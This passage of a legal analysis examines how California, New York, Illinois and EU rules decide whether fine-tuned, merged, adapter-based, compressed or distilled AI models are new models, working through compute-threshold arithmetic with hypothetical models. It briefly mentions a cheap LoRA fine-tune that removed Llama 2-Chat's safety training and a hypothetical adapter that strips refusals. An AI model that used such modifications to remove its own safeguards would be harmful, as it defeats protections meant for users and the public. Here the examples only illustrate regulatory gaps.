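As in Chin and Holtman's proposal for documented model boundaries, the company subject to the rule decides which versions count as substantially modified. However, it has to publish its criteria, so others can see if they are loose, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them. Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to explain how they decide which versions qualify.

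The phrase doesn't extend the law to outside modifiers, because only a frontier developer has to publish the report. It is also unclear whether Alder's developer must report a serious incident involving Alder-F. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and another company's fine-tune might not be one of "its" models, even though Alder's developer did nearly all the work of producing the weights.

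### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some models distilled from frontier models. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed the clause covering them and replaced the definition of a frontier model with California's. The New York State Senate's text keeps the phrase about modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the arithmetic for Alder-F, Alder-C and Elm-3 is the same as under California's law.

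Two differences between the New York and California laws could affect derivatives. New York, unlike California, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, so a university laboratory could further train an open frontier model on any scale without becoming subject to the act. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, also has broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements, and could use it to clarify what counts as a substantial modification. Cooley notes that California gave its agency no similar power.

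Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, uses the same compute clause but a shorter definition of a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and omits California's phrase "the person has used, or intends to use". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical". That is true for companies that train their own models, but the Illinois wording gives slightly less support to the narrow reading when a company fine-tunes someone else's. The natural meaning is still that the person who trains the model must use the computing power, and Illinois legislators probably did not mean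 to cover every fine-tuner by omitting that phrase.

US threshold rules came close to expressly settling how to treat fine-tuned versions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, contained two sentences about derivatives. One excluded the original developer from the definition "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version of that model". The other included the unaffiliated person if they met the definition's requirements for the modified version.

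LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted this amendment and three others on 21 May and passed the bill the same day. Edly-Allen filed two of the others after this one. The version that the Senate sent to the House doesn't contain the two sentences, so a later amendment presumably removed them. LegiScan lists no changes by the House, which passed the bill 110 to 0.

Senators may have cut the two sentences because the first was too broad and the second added little, rather than because they wanted original developers to answer for other people's fine-tunes. The first sentence didn't limit the exclusion to the modified version, so Alder's developer could have argued that it stopped being a frontier developer altogether, even for Alder, as soon as a stranger uploaded a fine-tune. The second made the modifier's status depend on the same definition and still didn't specify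 whose compute to count. Even so, a lawyer who wants to hold Alder's developer responsible for Alder-F can now point out that the Senate considered an express exemption and took it out.

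## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

California's law leaves it unclear whose computing power counts when one company trains another company's model further. The EU has a more definite answer, which is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rather than in the AI Act itself. The guidelines came out two weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

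The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it has said it will follow the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes mostly concern high-risk systems, prohibited practices and enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from the end of that month, still refers model providers to the guidelines.

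The duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also poses systemic risk. Alder took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, far above both thresholds.

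### One model from pre-training onwards

Under the Commission's approach, the lifecycle of an original provider's model begins with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the provider or its contractors do to the model afterwards, before or after release, it still counts as the same model. The Commission's reason is that providers develop models in overlapping steps, using techniques such as distillation, compression and merging, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

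This combines two of the identity tests described earlier, descent from one training run and continuity of developer. Product names don't matter, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, would be one model. Fable 5.2 would be the same model as Fable 5 if Anthropic made it by training Fable 5 further, but not if it came from a new pre-training run.

Updates to an existing model are still subject to the rules. The provider must keep the model's documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. It must also add the compute used for each update to the model's total. If a company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and then spends 4×10^23 on each of three updates, the third brings the total to 1.02×10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing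 the threshold, or of learning that it will.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. If a company released a model in July 2025 and retrained it heavily a year later, the retrained version would count as the same model and have the same deadline.

The answer is less clear if Alder's own developer makes Alder-C by training Alder on broad material with a further 8×10^25 FLOP. Alder-C seems better read as later development of the same model, because its training starts from Alder's weights and the Commission includes "any subsequent development" in the lifecycle, with no upper limit. But the guidelines define a large pre-training run as one that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data, which also describes Alder-C's training, so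 Alder-C could be read as a new model.

### When another company changes the model

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as the indicator of such a change. A modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

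The threshold is one-third of Alder's compute, or 6.7×10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $93 million at the prices used earlier. Alder-C's maker used 8×10^25 FLOP, so it is the provider of a new model. Alder-F's maker used 2×10^22 FLOP, which is too little to make it one.

The modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the model is published, the modifier can count its weights and estimate the compute at six operations per weight per training token, but it also needs to know the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources in the technical file that a provider keeps for the authorities, but not among the information the provider must give to companies that build on the model.

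If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

Alder used 20 times as much compute as the systemic-risk threshold, so the fallback limit is 20 times lower than the ordinary one. A company that fine-tuned Alder with 5×10^24 FLOP, at a cost of about $7 million, would be well below the ordinary limit but above the fallback. It would no longer count as a provider if it learned how much compute Alder took. Alder's developer can therefore affect whether other companies have legal duties by publishing or withholding that figure.

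| Further training of Alder | Another company, if it knows or can estimate Alder's compute | Another company, if it can't | Alder's own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-F (2×10^22 FLOP) | Not a provider | Not a provider | Still Alder |
| Medium fine-tune (5×10^24 FLOP) | Not a provider | Provider of a new model | Still Alder |
| Alder-C (8×10^25 FLOP) | Provider of a new model | Provider of a new model | Still Alder, on the better reading |

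When a modification is close to the one-third line, the result can also depend on the estimate of training compute. The guidelines accept any estimate that a provider judges accurate to within 30%. If the developer hadn't published Alder's training compute, estimates from about 1.5×10^26 to 2.9×10^26 FLOP would qualify. The one-third line could then be anywhere between 5.1×10^25 and 9.5×10^25 FLOP, and Alder-C could be on either side of it.

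The guidelines don't specify how to treat a series of modifications. If three companies in turn each trained Alder further with 5×10^25 FLOP, none would exceed the threshold alone, but the last version would have had 1.5×10^26 FLOP of further training, or 75% of the compute used to train Alder.

### Why the result depends on who makes the change

The last row of the table could describe a single file, because two companies that ran identical training on Alder's weights would end up with essentially the same weights. Yet one company would have updated an existing model and the other would have made a new one.

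This result makes more sense as a way for the Commission to assign duties than as an attempt to define what a model really is. Alder's developer already has to document Alder and assess its risks, and those duties continue through every update, so calling an update a new model would change little. Another company that modifies Alder has no such duties until the law assigns them.

The Commission gives three reasons for imposing a provider's obligations on anyone who modifies a model using more than one-third of its original training compute. A modification that large probably changes the model enough that authorities and customers need new documentation. It also probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. And if the original model posed systemic risk, its developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change that risk.

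The last reason suggests that Alder's developer should foresee smaller changes and allow for them in its own risk assessment, much as California's SB 1047 would have required. But the Commission doesn't say this explicitly. Alder-F's maker isn't a provider, and the lifecycle rule covers only what Alder's developer does or commissions, so it is unclear how far the developer must track Alder-F after a stranger has made it.

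The Commission uses a fraction of the original training compute, rather than a fixed amount, to treat large and small models alike. Training on a trillion tokens takes 6×10^23 FLOP for a model with 100 billion weights and a tenth of that for a model with 10 billion. If both models were originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, the extra trillion adds 10% to the original compute in each case. A fixed limit could catch the first modification and miss the second, even though both used the same data.

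An earlier draft, the European Commission AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), used fixed limits and applied them to the original developer as well. It set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, and the limits for modifications at a third of that and a third of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer's changes to its own model stayed below the limits, the result was a "model version". Above them, the result was a "distinct model" that needed separate documentation and, past the higher limit, normally its own systemic-risk assessment.

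Under the draft, Alder-F would have been a distinct model for documentation purposes even if Alder's own developer had made it, because the lower limit was only 3.3×10^21 FLOP, an amount of compute that costs about $4,600. The developer might have had to write new documentation every few weeks. If another company had made Alder-F, it would also have become a provider, but only for its own changes.

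Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the one-third threshold as unchanged except that it now applies only to downstream companies. This understates the difference, because the threshold was a third of a fixed figure and is now a third of the original model's actual compute. For Alder, the lower limit rose from 3.3×10^21 to 6.7×10^25 FLOP, a factor of 20,000.

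The final text also dropped a useful provision from the draft. If one company trains an open model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The draft would have made the second company the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew or should have known how much compute the first had used. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks.

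The second company used 22% of Hazel's compute, so under the final guidelines it probably isn't a provider, and Hazel's developer never crossed the threshold itself. If that developer had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission. This gap exists for original models trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a modifier can add up to a third of the original compute and bring the total past 10^25 without becoming a provider.

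The Commission could still argue in such a case that the change was significant, since it calls the one-third figure indicative and promises to assess cases individually. The FAQ weakens that argument because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that sentence could reasonably complain if the Commission later took a stricter view.

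A more general criticism is that compute measures how much training someone did, not what the training changed. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but defends it as reasonably easy to estimate. An alternative was to compare the models' behaviour directly. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, reports that work by its outside experts informed the guidelines. Those experts included Pacchiardi and colleagues, who considered both direct comparison and proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning.

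The AI Office assumed in its April draft that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The cheap LoRA attack on Llama 2-Chat undid the model's safety training with far less than one-third of the original compute, but it doesn't refute this assumption because the model was too small for the systemic-risk class.

### Who modifies a model that stays on its developer's servers?

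When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's interface, the customer chooses the training data, but the training runs on the developer's machines. The European Commission says in a footnote that it will decide case by case whether the customer or the developer modified the model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The developer normally keeps the weights, so the fine-tune would usually count as the developer's own modification and part of the original model's lifecycle. A customer that spent $111 million on fine-tuning this way might then have none of a provider's duties, while a company that used the same data and compute to fine-tune downloaded weights would have made a new model.

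There is a good argument for treating a customer's fine-tune as part of the original model when the model's developer hosts it, since the developer can inspect the training data and cut the customer off. But the developer may then have to cover thousands of customers' private datasets in documentation that it must keep up to date.

A company can also become the provider of a model without training it. Suppose Alder's developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, and a software company builds an unaltered copy of Alder into a product that it sells in France. The Commission would treat the software company as Alder's provider. If Alder's developer had not excluded the EU, the developer would be the provider, even if it had never sold anything there.

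### What a modifier who becomes a provider must do

The duties are fairly light when the original model doesn't pose systemic risk. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 6×10^23 FLOP and trains it further with 3×10^23, half the original amount. It must:

- write technical documentation for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model, covering its own changes;
- adopt a copyright policy for the data it used in the modification;
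- publish a summary of that data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

If the company releases the modified model under a genuinely free and open licence and publishes the weights, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

Alder-C's maker has many more duties. Because Alder is a model with systemic risk and the modification exceeded the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that Alder-C also has "high-impact capabilities". The maker must notify the Commission and report the amount of compute to two significant figures. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. All these duties apply even if the maker publishes the weights.

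The provider can argue in its notification that Alder-C is less capable than the most advanced models and so shouldn't be in the class. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model harmless, because it treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties rather than as grounds for exemption. So adding filters like Fable 5's to Alder-C wouldn't change its classification. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument.

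The two versions of the guidelines differ on whether the risk assessment covers all of Alder-C or only what its maker changed. In the April draft, the AI Office expressly required a new assessment of the whole modified model. The final text omits that sentence, and Orrick summarises the modifier's obligations as limited to the modification. But the Commission applies that limit to documentation, copyright and the data summary, and separately requires modifiers of systemic-risk models to meet the full set of additional duties. It also seems hard to test the danger of 8×10^25 FLOP of extra training without testing the resulting model.

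### Designation and the missing list

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. It writes in preliminary guidance that, for models that power AI agents, autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

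This method resembles the NSA's designation of frontier models in the United States, except that the criteria are public and the result is binding. The provider's additional duties start when the Commission tells it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new, detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold and failed to report it. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

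A designation would presumably apply throughout the model's lifecycle, so a version that the original developer had only trained further would still be covered, even if it were released under a different name. If another company modified the model beyond the one-third limit, the result would also count as a systemic-risk model, without a separate designation.

The Act requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it current while protecting trade secrets. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces the provision. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a list.

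The absence of a list matters most to a modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original took, because they may be unable to tell whether it poses systemic risk. If it does, the modifier can use 3.3×10^24 FLOP, worth about $4.6 million, before becoming a provider. If it doesn't, the limit is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, worth about $46,000. The higher limit could also change, since it is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review.

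Enforcement hasn't made the class more visible so far either. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received it. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The article doesn't mention any request about whether a modifier had become a provider, so there may not have been a real dispute over the one-third rule yet.

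### Comparing a new model with a reference model

Providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. Its chapter on these models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

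Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI normally have to bring in independent evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip this if it shows that its model is similarly safe to another model that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similar safety. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that signatories needn't publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for a similarly safe model.

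Alder-C could be a new model under the guidelines and still qualify, if Alder already complied with the code. Suppose Alder-C's maker spent the 8×10^25 FLOP mainly on teaching Alder to write better Finnish and Hungarian. The maker might be able to show that Alder-C was no better than Alder at hacking or biology and so avoid the outside evaluation, though it would still be responsible for the model. If the training had made Alder-C a much better programmer, the maker probably couldn't show this. Either way, the maker would need to know a good deal about how Alder's developer had tested Alder.

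The Future of Life Institute's letter used a comparison with GPT-4 to impose a restriction, whereas the code exempts models from outside evaluation if they resemble a reference model. As models improve, fewer will resemble an old reference model, so more will need outside evaluation.

Small differences could still add up if a signatory compared each model with the one before it. The signatory could prevent this by comparing every model with one that had itself gone through a full outside evaluation.

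## How do merges, adapters and compressed copies fit the definitions?

The EU's one-third rule depends on how much training a modifier did. Merging two models or compressing one takes almost no training, and an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. All three therefore fit awkwardly into rules that legislators and officials wrote mainly with fine-tuning in mind.

### The arithmetic of merging

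Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to show the two main methods. Suppose Alder, its light fine-tune Alder-F and its much longer continuation Alder-C have these values in the same three positions:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Alder-F | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Alder-C | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Alder-M (even average of Alder-F and Alder-C) | 0.56 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
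| Alder-F minus Alder | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Alder-C minus Alder | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Alder plus both differences | 0.62 | −0.40 | 0.28 |

An average can also include more of one parent than the other. With 25% of Alder-F and 75% of Alder-C, the first weight is 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.58.

The other method, task arithmetic, works with the differences. Subtracting Alder from Alder-F leaves a record of what the fine-tuning changed, which researchers call a task vector. The modifier multiplies each task vector by a chosen number and adds the results to the base model. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training in several stages, gives the general formula, which for two fine-tunes is:

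merged = base + λ₁ × (first fine-tune − base) + λ₂ × (second fine-tune − base)

If the two multipliers add up to 1, the result is a weighted average, so setting both to 0.5 gives Alder-M again. Setting both to 1 gives the result in the last row of the table. Each ability responds differently to the size of its multiplier.

Averaging two models makes sense only if the same position does the same job in both. Suppose the first unit of a layer responds to French and the second to computer code in one network, but the roles are reversed in another network that was trained separately. Their average has two units that each respond weakly to both. Song and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a simple network with L layers of n units has (n!)^L arrangements that compute exactly the same thing. Two separate training runs have almost no chance of arriving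 at the same arrangement.

Fine-tunes of one base avoid this because each unit mostly keeps its original function. The fine-tunes also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for trained models, under which the error of an equal-weight average exceeds the mean of its parents' errors by at most a constant times the square of the distance between the parents. A common ancestor isn't strictly necessary, because software can reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but the units' typical outputs may still differ.

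Nearly every merge that works combines models from a single family, which makes it easier to apply a rule that covers a model's descendants. Alder-M, for example, descends from Alder whichever parent one traces. Merges are harder to handle when a rule has to measure the training behind them or decide who is responsible for them.

### What published merges have achieved

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at the German company TNG Technology Consulting merged two of the largest open models, both with 671 billion weights and both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3-0324 answers directly, while R1 writes out its reasoning first. The researchers tried many proportions, and every merge worked. General ability mostly changed gradually with R1's share, but use of the marker that ends a passage of reasoning changed abruptly. Merges usually produced the marker when R1's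 share was 50.4% or more, and generally didn't when it was lower.

The version TNG released, R1T, wasn't an even blend. DeepSeek's models contain many specialised blocks, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. TNG took most of these blocks from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, without any further training. Klagges and colleagues reported that R1T was about as capable as R1 and used about 40% fewer output tokens. TNG then made R1T2, which added a third parent, the updated R1-0528. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, a copy of TNG's documentation that another user uploaded, gives these scores:

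| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | – | 5.5 |

R1T looks weaker in this table than in the original paper, and TNG acknowledges that its newer tests show a larger gap between R1T and R1. R1T2 is more impressive. It mostly scores between its best and worst parents, but it hallucinates less than any of them, so a regulator couldn't safely predict a merge's behaviour from tests of its parents. Small differences in the table mean little, because TNG mostly compared its own measurements with others' published scores. In *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), TNG Technology Consulting also estimated that R1T2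 was more than twice as fast as R1-0528.

By 2026 developers were merging checkpoints within their own training runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaging recent checkpoints raised scores by 2 to 4 points during the main phase of training. The advantage had largely disappeared by the end, but the developers still chose a merge as the final base model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, so no training step produced the weights released under that name. It reports that such averages were consistently stronger than any of the individual checkpoints in them.

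*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found that a merge that averaged 13 late checkpoints ranked best overall, but the gains were small and the developers kept an unmerged checkpoint.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) instead trained separate experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, then merged their weights. *Model Merging* considers this method more relevant to open models than to closed frontier models, which developers increasingly train as generalists. But companies that build on open models are also the most likely to be modifying another developer's model.

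### Whose compute does a merge contain?

Averaging two models takes about two operations per weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is 2×10^11 operations, which one GPU could do in well under a second once the files were loaded. If a law counted only these operations, it would treat Alder-M as having used almost no training compute.

The European Commission (2025) deals with this in the annex to its guidelines. When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute that went into the combined weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. For Alder-M, there are two ways to do the sum:

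- Counting each training run once gives 2×10^26 for Alder, 2×10^22 for Alder-F's fine-tuning and 8×10^25 for Alder-C's, or about 2.8×10^26 FLOP.
- Adding the two parents' totals gives 2.0002×10^26 + 2.8×10^26, or about 4.8×10^26 FLOP, because it counts Alder's training twice.

The annex doesn't specify whether to count a training run's compute once or once for each merged checkpoint that came from it. Counting each run once is much more sensible, since otherwise an average of six late checkpoints from one run would appear to have taken nearly six times the run's compute.

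Both totals put Alder-M far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, but the counting method could matter for a real merge such as R1T2, whose three parents all descend from DeepSeek-V3. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Counting V3's training three times, once for each parent, gives 9.9×10^24 FLOP, and the parents' later training might push the total over the threshold. Counting it once leaves R1T2 well below the threshold, unless the later training was much larger than seems likely.

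Whether the person who makes a merge becomes a provider is a separate question. The one-third test compares a modification with the original model, but a merge has no obvious original, so the same finished file can give different results depending on which model is treated as the original. If it is Alder-C, adding Alder-F contributes 2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.007% of Alder-C's total. If it is Alder-F, adding Alder-C contributes 8×10^25 FLOP, or 40%.

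The better reading is that only the modifier's own compute counts, so whoever averaged the two models isn't a provider. The annex's rule, as written, can't apply to modifications, because it also covers using existing weights as a starting point. If it did, even Alder-F's maker would have to count all of Alder's training compute, and every hobbyist who fine-tuned a general-purpose model would become a provider.

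However, this reading leaves a gap. Suppose five companies each train Alder in a different specialism with 2×10^25 FLOP, and a sixth averages the five models. Each specialist took 10% of Alder's compute and the averaging took almost none, so none of the six companies is a provider. If one company trained all five specialists, as the K2-Horizon developers did with their own experts, it would use 10^26 FLOP, half of Alder's compute. The Commission could reasonably treat that as one large modification.

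In its documentation for R1T2, TNG advises people in the EU either to assess whether they comply with the AI Act or to stop using the model. This may be more cautious than the Act requires, since its duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, not on all users.

California's SB 53 has no special rule for merges. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the clause on counting compute refers to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular. Alder-M has two preceding models, but the singular makes little difference there because each traces back to a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The wording matters more near that threshold. Suppose Elm took 7×10^25 FLOP to train, two companies each train it further with 2×10^25, and a third company averages the two resulting models. If other companies' modifications count at all, tracing one parent gives 9×10^25 FLOP, while including both gives 1.1×10^26.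 Under California's codes, the singular generally includes the plural, so the higher total is at least arguable.

### Did SB 1047 reach merges?

SB 1047 probably covered merges, although it never mentioned them by name. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Merging models by averaging their weights uses no data, so it isn't fine-tuning. But the bill's definition of a "post-training modification" includes changing a model's capabilities "by any means", which is broad enough to include a merge.

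A merge would therefore be a derivative if it was a copy of a covered model with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". A defence lawyer could object that Alder-M isn't obviously a copy of either parent, and that the merge is related to fine-tuning because what it takes from Alder-F came from fine-tuning. The first objection is weak, because the merge is arithmetically the same as copying Alder-C and moving its weights halfway towards Alder-F's. The second depends on whether "unrelated to" just means "other than".

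The clause on copies "combined with other software" is a useful alternative. An exception to the bill's definition of critical harm refers to "other software, including other models". If a model counts as software, Alder-M is a copy of Alder-C combined with Alder-F.

Making the merge would not have given anyone a developer's duties, because a developer had to do the initial training or a large enough fine-tune. Alder's developer and Alder-C's maker would each have had to consider such modifications in their safety protocols, but the bill doesn't specify how they would have shared responsibility for Alder-M. It also doesn't specify how a company would have been treated if it had trained five specialists from Alder and merged them. Each fine-tune would have been below the limit of 3×10^25 operations, and the merge would have involved no fine-tuning, but the five fine-tunes together would have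 used 10^26 operations.

### Is an adapter a derivative?

An adapter file contains none of Alder's weights and is useless without them, so its maker can publish it without publishing a model. Afdideh and colleagues classify LoRA as a partial and modular change.

Each of SB 1047's categories of derivative required a copy of a covered model, so an adapter file alone wasn't a derivative. A user who loaded the adapter with a covered model would have made one, even though the adapter's maker chose the training data and the user only ran a program.

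It's less clear which category the pair belonged to. Training an adapter leaves Alder's own weights frozen, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't fine-tuning as the bill defined it. The pair would then be a copy with some other modification, and the $10 million minimum for fine-tunes wouldn't apply. On a literal reading, a $200 adapter that removed Alder's refusals would create a derivative, while an ordinary fine-tune with the same effect would not. Permanently adding the adapter's numbers to Alder's weights could change the category again without noticeably changing the model's behaviour.

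Developers sometimes merge an adapter into its base model before release. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model whose developers trained an adapter on top of compressed base weights, then added the adapter to the base and saved the result as ordinary 16-bit weights. Anyone who downloads the model therefore gets neither a compressed copy nor an adapter.

The EU's one-third test depends on the compute used to modify a model, not the size of the resulting file. Training a LoRA adapter takes roughly two-thirds of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, because the text must still run through the whole model and corrections must be sent back through it. Training an adapter under 1% of Alder's size could therefore exceed the limit of 6.7×10^25 FLOP, though few companies would spend the $93 million needed. The guidelines don't specify whether publishing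 only the adapter would count as placing a modified model on the market. It makes most sense to treat the person who trained the adapter as the modifier, and the adapter and base model together as the derivative, since the adapter does nothing on its own.

### Compressed copies

Compression can change nearly every stored number in a model and leave its performance almost intact. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed Meta's OPT-175B from 16 bits per weight to 4. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, rose from 8.34 to 8.37, compared with 10.54 after plain rounding to 4 bits.

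Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, pruned half the weights of OPT-175B, and its perplexity fell slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. OPT-175B is an old model, and perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, so it could hide changes in rare skills or in refusals. But the results show that the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much performance has changed.

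SB 1047's categories fit compressed copies poorly. Alder-Q isn't an "unmodified copy", and "post-training modification" doesn't fit well either, because its maker tried not to modify its capabilities. If the maker used GPTQ, the compression might count as fine-tuning, because GPTQ adjusts weights by exposing the model to additional data. It runs 128 passages of text through the model and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it has rounded. A court would probably have treated Alder-Q as a copy anyway, or relied on the clause about other software.

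The EU guidelines are clearer. If Alder's developer makes Alder-Q, then Alder-Q is still the same model as Alder. If another company makes it, that company uses far too little compute to become a provider. But the guidelines don't settle whether that company's file is still Alder or a modified model without a new provider.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, on the narrow reading of "frontier developer" | EU guidelines, if another company made it |
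|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Q | Probably a derivative, though no category fits exactly | Frontier model, but its maker isn't a frontier developer | Maker isn't a provider; no answer on whether it is still Alder |
| Adapter file alone | Not a derivative | No express answer | No express answer |
| Alder with a small adapter | Derivative; the category is unclear | Frontier model, but the adapter's maker isn't a frontier developer | Adapter's maker isn't a provider |
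| Alder-M | Probably a derivative; no answer on how the developers share responsibility | Frontier model, but its maker isn't a frontier developer | Above the systemic-risk threshold; no answer on which parent is the original, but its maker probably isn't a provider |

SB 53 would require Alder's own developer to publish a new transparency report for Alder-Q only if it was a new or "substantially modified" model, which a good 4-bit copy probably isn't. A heavily pruned copy is harder to rule out. Developers who remove most of a model's weights usually have to retrain what remains, often on the original model's outputs, so the smaller model gets some of its abilities from the original's weights and some from distillation.

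## Is a model trained on another model's outputs its derivative?

A pruned and retrained model derives from both the original's weights and its outputs, but a distilled model may derive only from the outputs. Dune, for example, was trained on Alder's answers but shares none of its weights.

### One student with two parents

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1. To make the largest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 800,000 examples. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems, such as mathematics and code. The rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

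Calling R1 the teacher is imprecise. DeepSeek collected the worked solutions from a checkpoint partway through R1's development and took part of the remaining data from its older model V3. It used the same 800,000 examples to train both the students and R1, which then went through a final round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek reported these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
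|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

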